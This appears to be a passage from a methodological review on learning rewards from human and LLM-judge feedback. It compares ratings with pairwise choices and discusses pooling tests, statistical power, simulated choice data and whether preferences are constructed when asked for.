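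Ties complicate this result as well. On pairs built to be equally good, judges gave both items the same score 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A small bonus for style could therefore be the same in both modes but not show up in the scores.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote one answer that followed all its formatting instructions and others that broke one, two or three of them. When the style was unchanged, judges usually identified the better answer in both modes. When the faulty answers were made more assertive, accuracy dropped sharply in direct comparisons, especially with one or two broken instructions, but stayed about the same for separate scores. Since judges could detect the broken instructions in both modes, a difference in noise alone wouldn't produce this pattern. The modes seem to differ in their attribute weights,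 with assertiveness counting for more, relative to following instructions, when the judge sees two answers together.

The four judges were Llama and Qwen models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, well behind the best current models. The experiment doesn't show whether people change their weights in the same way, so a developer shouldn't apply a correction learned from these judges to human feedback.

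### Experts who rated and compared the same paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts answer in both modes, which removed one weakness of the earlier human data. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 works on brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first rated every painting from one to five. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs in their genre.

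The experts agreed more with one another when comparing paintings than when rating them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from zero to one, averaged 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and dimension. Each painting received one rating per expert and dimension but appeared in about 24 comparisons, which would by itself make the rankings from comparisons more stable. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced higher agreement when they equalised the number of judgements. The full set of comparisons took about 108 hours, while the ratings took 7.

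The ratings also show why a model needs a separate offset and scale for each person. One expert's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of ones and fives ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. These habits can't explain the difference in W, which depends only on each expert's rank order, but they would distort an average of raw marks.

All these figures describe agreement between experts within one mode. They suggest that ratings are noisier but don't show whether an expert's ratings and comparisons reflect the same values. Zhao and colleagues assume that they do when they combine the two. They infer a latent quality q mostly from the comparisons, then use a few paintings with nearly unanimous ratings to convert it into marks:

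score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a·q + b)))

This link has a fixed S-shape that flattens near one and five, with the same a and b for all genres and dimensions. Two ways of estimating q gave almost identical scores (rank correlation 0.995). Both used the same comparisons and reference paintings, so this result shows that the calculation is stable but doesn't show that the two modes agree.

### What current reward-learning methods leave free

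Most reward-learning methods either barely let parameters vary between feedback types or let them vary freely. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated a separate rationality level, β, for each feedback type, where earlier work had often set β to one for all of them. They told people which reward to pursue, then asked for feedback on that reward. Because the reward was known, its scale couldn't be confused with the noise in the feedback.

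In their simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treated mistakes as firm evidence. Fitting β also helped when simulated people cared too much about immediate rewards, but not when they were too optimistic about outcomes. A noise parameter can therefore absorb some systematic biases, but not all. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by making the controls slippery. Fitting β made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

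In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by contrast, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each of six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features, and preferences between such descriptions. They then combined the models' outputs. They simulated the feedback from one true reward per task, so differences between the models reflect how much each type reveals about the reward and how the training uses it, not values that change with the mode.

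Other methods fall in between. The 2026 work on sustainable LLM evaluation described earlier models each judge's severity as an offset and uses a fixed weight to balance numerical marks against preferences. That weight works much like an assumed noise level, since with normal errors, halving the weight on the marks has the same effect on the estimates as doubling the marks' error variance. MAVRL's cutpoints allow a curved link, but it still fits a single reward to all the feedback.

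| Method | Shared by all modes | Specific to a mode | Most freedom allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Reward | β | Noise |
| *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* | Utilities | Noise, rating threshold | Offset |
| LLM evaluation with judge severity | Abilities | Severity of each judge | Offset |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Qualities | Noise, offset and scale of ratings | Scale |
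| Fageot and colleagues | Scores and weights | Rating threshold, spread of answers | Link of a chosen shape |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qualities | S-shaped curve for ratings | Link of a chosen shape |
| MAVRL | Reward | Rating cutpoints | Flexible link |
| Metz and colleagues | Nothing | Whole reward model | Separate models |

None of these methods gives each mode its own attribute weights while also pulling them toward shared ones.

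### An experiment on mode-specific weights

Researchers could test the missing option by extending the design with broken instructions to human judges. For each prompt, they would write a correct answer and a faulty one, each in a plain and an assertive version. The same judges would rate single answers and choose between pairs, with half starting with ratings and half with choices. They would see some questions twice so that researchers could estimate the noise ceiling.

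The most useful pairs compare a plain, correct answer with an assertive, faulty one, because a change in the ratio of the weights on correctness and assertiveness can reverse the choice. Pairs that differ in only one feature would measure each weight separately.

They would then fit four models to the answers: a noise-only model, one with an offset and a flexible link for ratings, one with partially pooled weights, and a separate model for each mode. To measure the transfer gain for each, they would hold out whole prompts and repeat the fit with several amounts of training data. They could use a third mode, such as a thumbs-up button, to calculate the unseen-mode score.

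The sample would have to be fairly large. When choices are close to even, 1,000 choices between an assertive and a plain answer give a standard error of about 0.06 on the logistic scale for the weight on assertiveness. If 1,000 ratings are equally informative, the difference between the modes has a standard error of 0.09, so a true deviation of 0.2 would be barely detectable. With 4,000 answers per mode, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.045. Repeated answers from the same people carry less information than independent ones, so a study that used them would need more answers.

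The painting data could support a simpler first attempt. Researchers could treat brushwork, colour, composition and conception as features and estimate how much each contributes to overall quality, separately for ratings and comparisons. When modelling one expert's overall judgments, they would use feature scores from the other experts in the genre, so that the same person's errors don't affect both. Each genre has 250 overall ratings and 3,060 overall comparisons but only 50 paintings, and works with fine brushwork probably tend to be well composed too. The four weights would therefore be hard to separate, and the prior on their deviations would considerably affect the estimates.

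## Telling real disagreement from overfitting

When ratings and choices give different weights to a feature, the gap may come from how people respond in the two modes or from accidents of the dataset. The gap is a real disagreement if it recurs with new items and new answers, and overfitting if it doesn't. In the earlier example, two reckless people inflated the prize weight, which would return to normal in a new sample. A quirk about a single bet isn't a real disagreement about weights either, even if everyone who prices that bet shows it, because it barely helps predict the prices of other bets.

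### Freeing one kind of parameter at a time

A developer can apply this definition in steps:

1. Fit the noise-only model, adding an offset and a scale wherever the modes use different units.
2. Free one more kind of parameter, starting with the link shape and then moving to the attribute weights.
3. Hold out whole items and check whether the extra freedom improves the log score.
4. Estimate the deviation again from new items and new answers.
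5. Keep the parameter free only if prediction improves and the deviation returns with the same sign and a similar size. Otherwise, go back to the shared value before trying the next kind.

The first check is for noise, because a noisier mode shrinks every raw weight. In *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999) argue that researchers should rule out a difference in noise before treating a difference in weights as real. They reviewed many published studies in marketing, transport and environmental economics, and concluded that noise was the most likely explanation for many of the reported differences.

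They suggest plotting one mode's weights against the other's as a first check. If the modes differ only in noise, the points lie on a straight line through the origin. In the earlier example with an entry fee, the weights on chance and fee are half as large in rating as in choosing, so both points lie on a line with a slope of one half. The prize weight is 0.20 in both modes, which puts it well above the line. The graph ignores sampling error, so it can only help identify which weights to test.

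The link step comes before the weights step because a curved link can look like a change in weights. If ratings flatten near the top of the scale and most of the top bets have large prizes, a straight-line model will underestimate the prize weight in ratings. If the order of the steps changes the result, the data can't distinguish a curved link from a change in weights, and the developer needs items that can, such as mediocre bets with large prizes.

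The two conditions in the last step catch different mistakes. A developer who tests ten weights at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. A developer who tries many models on the same held-out answers will eventually find a model that does well by luck. Testing on new data exposes both errors. But a deviation can also replicate reliably and still be too small to improve any prediction.

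A significant result in only one mode doesn't show that the modes differ. Inferring a difference from it is a common mistake, which Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists among the reasons why studies with too little data seem to find such differences. Suppose a weight is 0.7 in pricing and 0.5 in choosing, each with a standard error of 0.3. Only the first is significantly above zero, but the difference is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.42, which is no evidence of disagreement.

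### How much data a difference needs

In the running example, the payoff weight is 1.0 in choosing and 1.6 in pricing, each with a standard error s of 0.3. The difference has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42. At the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

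(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.42 = 1.2

So the difference between the modes would have to be about as large as the weight to be detectable. Quadrupling the data in each mode halves the standard errors and lowers the detectable difference to 0.6.

If the true difference is 0.6, the original dataset has a 29% chance of detecting it. The estimates that reach significance average about 1.1, because smaller ones don't pass the threshold. A developer who plans a replication with 80% power to detect a difference of 1.1 will have about 33% power to detect the true difference, so the replication will probably fail even though the disagreement is real.

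Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why such differences need so much data. An interaction is a difference between two groups in the size of an effect, and a difference between two modes' weights has the same structure. With balanced data, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, estimating it with the same relative precision takes 4², or 16, times as much data. In the running example, the average weight is 1.3 and the difference is 0.6, so the factor is about 19. It would be four if the difference were as large as the average weight. Gelman advises researchers to accept uncertainty about interactions instead of searching for statistically significant ones.

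Failing to detect a difference is therefore weak evidence that the modes agree. Even if the two estimated weights were identical, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.83 to 0.83. To argue that the modes agree, the developer has to specify the smallest difference that would matter, such as one that would change which bet ranks first, and then collect enough data to exclude it. Excluding differences larger than 0.3 would take almost eight times the original data, even if the estimated difference is exactly zero.

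A significance test is also stricter than prediction requires. Separate weights predict better on average than one common weight whenever the true difference is larger than the standard error of its estimate, here 0.42. Differences between 0.42 and 1.2 are therefore worth modelling, although a test will often miss them. Held-out prediction is also unreliable for detecting them. With a true difference of 0.6 and a held-out set as large as the training set, separate weights improve the log score by only half a point on average, while noise in the held-out answers moves the gain by about 1.4 points in either direction. One split of a small dataset therefore can't settle whether to let the weight differ between modes.

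### The likelihood ratio test

The standard test for pooling, which Swait and Louviere proposed in 1993, looks at all the weights together. The developer fits a separate model to each mode, and then a pooled model in which the modes share their weights up to a scale factor. The test compares the log-likelihoods L, which are log scores on the answers used for fitting:

statistic = 2 × (L for mode 1 + L for mode 2 − L for the pooled model)

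The separate models always fit at least as well as the pooled model because they have more parameters. With K attributes, the separate models have 2K weights in total, while the pooled model has K weights and one ratio of noise levels, a difference of K − 1 parameters. If the modes differ only in noise, the likelihood-ratio statistic follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples.

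The three weights on chance, prize and fee give two degrees of freedom. If the separate log-likelihoods are −600 and −650 and the pooled one is −1,254, the statistic is 8, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 5.99, so the test rejects pooling. The developer can then free the weights that seem to differ and keep the others shared.

Hensher and colleagues explain how to apply the test to ratings by fitting them with cutpoints, as in the ordered logit model. In one example, Morikawa combined real choices between rail and car in the Netherlands with graded comparisons from a survey. The test didn't reject proportional weights, and the survey weights were 0.27 times as large as those from real trips. Hensher and colleagues count more than a dozen such tests across many kinds of data, with few serious rejections, and conclude that the burden of proof is now on researchers who believe the weights differ.

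That conclusion is too strong for response modes in general. Some of those tests may have had little power, and the examples mostly compare survey answers with real choices about travel and recreation. Cash prices for gambles are a harder case, as Collins and James's results show. The test also compares only full pooling with separate models, so a rejection doesn't show that separate models would predict better than partially pooled ones. With very large datasets, it rejects pooling over trivial differences. If s were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the test would have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.04.

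Repeated answers from the same person also cause false rejections. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, note that a popular way of pooling surveys with real choices assumes independent observations, although each person usually answers several survey questions. Suppose this dependence triples the true variance of every estimated weight. The test statistic is then three times too large on average, and with two degrees of freedom, a test that should reject valid pooling 5% of the time rejects it 37% of the time. Hensher and colleagues recommend a model with random terms shared across each person's answers. When they fitted one to data on commuting in six Australian cities, they found no statistically significant difference in noise between the survey and real trips.

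### Six simulated cases

Helveston and colleagues tried the likelihood ratio test on simulated data, where they knew the true weights. Each dataset had 1,000 purchases, each from a choice of 15 products, and 1,500 survey choices, each among three products. Buyers cared about price, one visible feature and one hidden feature, such as a car's styling. The fitted model left out the hidden feature, as most real models do, and the survey products didn't have it. The researchers wanted to estimate how much buyers would pay for the visible feature.

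In half the simulated cases, better-styled products also cost more, with a correlation of 0.5. Because the model doesn't include styling, buyers in these cases seem to mind high prices less than they really do. By a rough calculation at the simulation's settings, this halves the apparent weight on price and so doubles the apparent dollar value of the visible feature. The survey could also be biased, since respondents valued the feature at half, the same as, or twice what buyers did, depending on the case.

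The two purchase settings and three survey settings give six combinations. Helveston and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each and tested pooling at the 10% level. They then repeated the experiment with all 1,000 buyers choosing from a single set of 15 products.

| Value from purchases | Value from survey | Effect of pooling | Pooling rejected, 1,000 choice sets | Pooling rejected, one choice set |
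|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Too low | Pulls the estimate too low | 100% | 88% |
| Correct | Correct | Adds data without bias | 11% | 81% |
| Correct | Too high | Pulls the estimate too high | 100% | 92% |
| Too high | Too low | Errors partly cancel | 100% | 97% |
| Too high | Correct | Reduces the error from purchases | 100% | 85% |
| Too high | Too high | Leaves the error in place | 12% | 80% |

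With 1,000 choice sets, the test correctly detected whether the two sources agreed, but agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. When the estimates from both sources were too high by a similar amount, the test rejected pooling in only 12% of datasets, close to the 10% expected for sources that agree. When the sources were wrong in opposite directions, the test rejected pooling every time, even though the pooled estimate was better than either one alone. The test also rejected pooling every time when only the purchases were biased. In that case, the pooled estimate was better than the one from purchases but worse than the one from the survey.

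With a single choice set, the test rejected valid pooling in 81% of datasets. All the buyers saw the same 15 products, so a product with attractive styling drew extra purchases from everyone. The model treated the purchases as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about price and the visible feature, even though they all reflected the same 15 hidden values. False rejections fell toward 10% as the number of choice sets rose to 1,000, but adding buyers doesn't fix the problem.

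The same thing can happen when a thousand people price the same six bets. If people find one long shot's prize especially exciting, its high prices may lead the model to fit a larger prize weight in pricing, and a thousand reactions to that one bet will count as overwhelming evidence in the test. Holding out whole bets guards against this mistake.

Helveston and colleagues also tried giving each product its own constant to absorb its hidden appeal, much like an item-specific bias. This requires the same product to appear at several prices. With ten choice sets, the constants reduced how often the test rejected pooling from 94% to 9% of datasets when the survey was correct, and raised it from 86% to 100% when the survey was too high. With three choice sets, the constants removed the bias in the purchases but left too little information to detect the bias in the survey, so the test rejected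 pooling in only 23% of datasets when the survey was too high.

The pooled estimate also depends on how much data each source supplies. When the purchase estimate was too high and the survey estimate too low, raising the number of survey choices from 750 to 3,000 increased the survey's share of the information from 41% to 81% and moved the pooled estimate toward the survey's. How well the two errors cancel therefore depends partly on sample size.

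The simulations gave everyone the same weights and didn't include partial pooling, though Helveston and colleagues expect hierarchical models to have the same problems. They advise researchers to ask whether each data source could yield unbiased estimates before deciding whether to pool. Of the 29 earlier pooling studies they reviewed, only one had considered this kind of bias in purchase data.

### The argument for a shared value

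If agreement between modes doesn't show that they are right, using a pooled estimate as a person's reward needs a separate argument. It has three premises:

1. The person has a value that doesn't depend on the response mode.
2. The modes' distortions of this value are exchangeable and centred on zero.
3. The prior on the between-mode spread is about right.

The pooled estimate is therefore closer to the true value, on average, than an estimate from one mode. In the running example with τ at 0.3, a single mode's payoff weight has a root-mean-square error of 0.42, which combines 0.3 from distortion and 0.3 from sampling. Averaging two modes reduces the error to 0.30.

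### Whether people have a value to find

Some psychologists reject the idea that a value exists apart from the mode. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the form of the question affects the result. He quotes a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best.

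Part of his evidence comes from the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers chose between these two bets about equally often:

P-bet: 11/12 chance to win 12 chips, 1/12 chance to lose 24

$-bet: 2/12 chance to win 79 chips, 10/12 chance to lose 5

Of those who chose the P-bet, 87% asked a higher price for the $-bet. A similar pattern appeared outside gambling, in a study where 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other participants instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the one that saved more lives.

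Reversals alone can't prove that no stable value exists, since people who have a stable value but perceive it poorly would also answer inconsistently. Slovic notes that reversals disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have discovered what they wanted, or they may have learned to give consistent answers. Slovic also applies his view mainly to complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar options. It is a weaker objection to assuming stable values in judgements such as which of two videos looks sharper, where ratings and comparisons agree closely.

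A developer who only wants to predict answers doesn't have to settle whether the shared value exists in people's minds. Prediction only requires the modes to be exchangeable, so that the weights in one mode are informative about the weights in another. The shared value can be a statistical average with no counterpart in anyone's mind. For example, pulling noisy measurements of several siblings' heights toward the family average makes them more accurate, even if nobody in the family is of average height. Constructed preferences can be just as predictable if people construct them in similar ways each time. The transfer gain shows whether pooling improves prediction, whatever the shared value represents.

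An agent that acts on the shared value needs more than accurate predictions. Suppose three options have these scores on two features:

| Option | First feature | Second feature | Value in choosing (weights 3 and 1) | Value in rating (weights 1 and 3) | Value with average weights (2 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

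People choose A and give B the highest rating, but an agent with the average weights picks C. If there is a true set of weights and the two modes distort it in opposite directions, C may be what people want most. If there is no true set of weights, C is a compromise between two ways of asking, and the developer has to defend it as fair.

Slovic's answer is to construct values more carefully. He cites a proposal that survey designers should work like architects building a defensible statement of value, rather than archaeologists uncovering one. A developer could show people their conflicting answers and ask them to resolve the conflict. But that request is another response mode, and the answers may depend on how the conflict is presented.

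### Shared bias and unequal modes

Even if a true value exists, the distortions may not be centred on zero. Suppose every mode inflates the weight on style by about 0.5, because people pay more attention to style in any survey than in daily life. The modes then give similar estimates, so the estimated spread is small and the pooled estimate looks precise. With two modes, a spread of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1 for each mode's estimate, the pooled estimate of the shared weight has a standard error of 0.1 but is about five standard errors from the truth.

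Adding more modes of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Cross-mode prediction doesn't reveal the problem either, as the earlier example of buying and selling prices showed. The developer needs evidence with different weaknesses, such as whether people are still satisfied with an outcome after living with it. Such evidence can also be biased, as the simulated purchases were.

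Exchangeability fails if the developer knows that one mode is less distorted than the other. Suppose outside evidence indicates that distortions have a standard deviation of 0.1 in choosing and 0.5 in pricing. If the estimated weights are 1.0 in choosing and 1.6 in pricing, each with a standard error of 0.3, the best estimate of the shared weight is 1.14, compared with 1.3 if both modes are assumed to have the same spread. The correction is easy once the two spreads are known, but they can't be estimated from the dataset, which shows only how far the modes differ.

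### A wrong guess about the spread

Mistakes about τ do less damage. Take two equally precise modes with standard error s, and let the developer assume a spread of τₐ when the true spread is τ. Partial pooling still estimates each mode's weight better on average than separate models do, as long as

τ² < 2τₐ² + s²

With s and τₐ both at 0.3, pooling helps unless the true spread is above 0.52. Even if the developer assumes a spread of only 0.1, pooling still helps up to a true spread of 0.33. Because the formula includes s², the assumed spread can be further off when data are scarce, which is also when τ is hardest to estimate.

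The shared weight is the midpoint whatever τ is, although a τ that is too small makes it look more certain than it is.

The choice of τ matters more when the modes have unequal amounts of data. In the earlier example with a standard error of 0.1 for choosing, raising τ from 0.1 to 1 moves the shared payoff weight from 1.10 to 1.29. A developer with many choices and few prices should therefore compute the shared weight for several values of τ and check whether the agent's decisions change.
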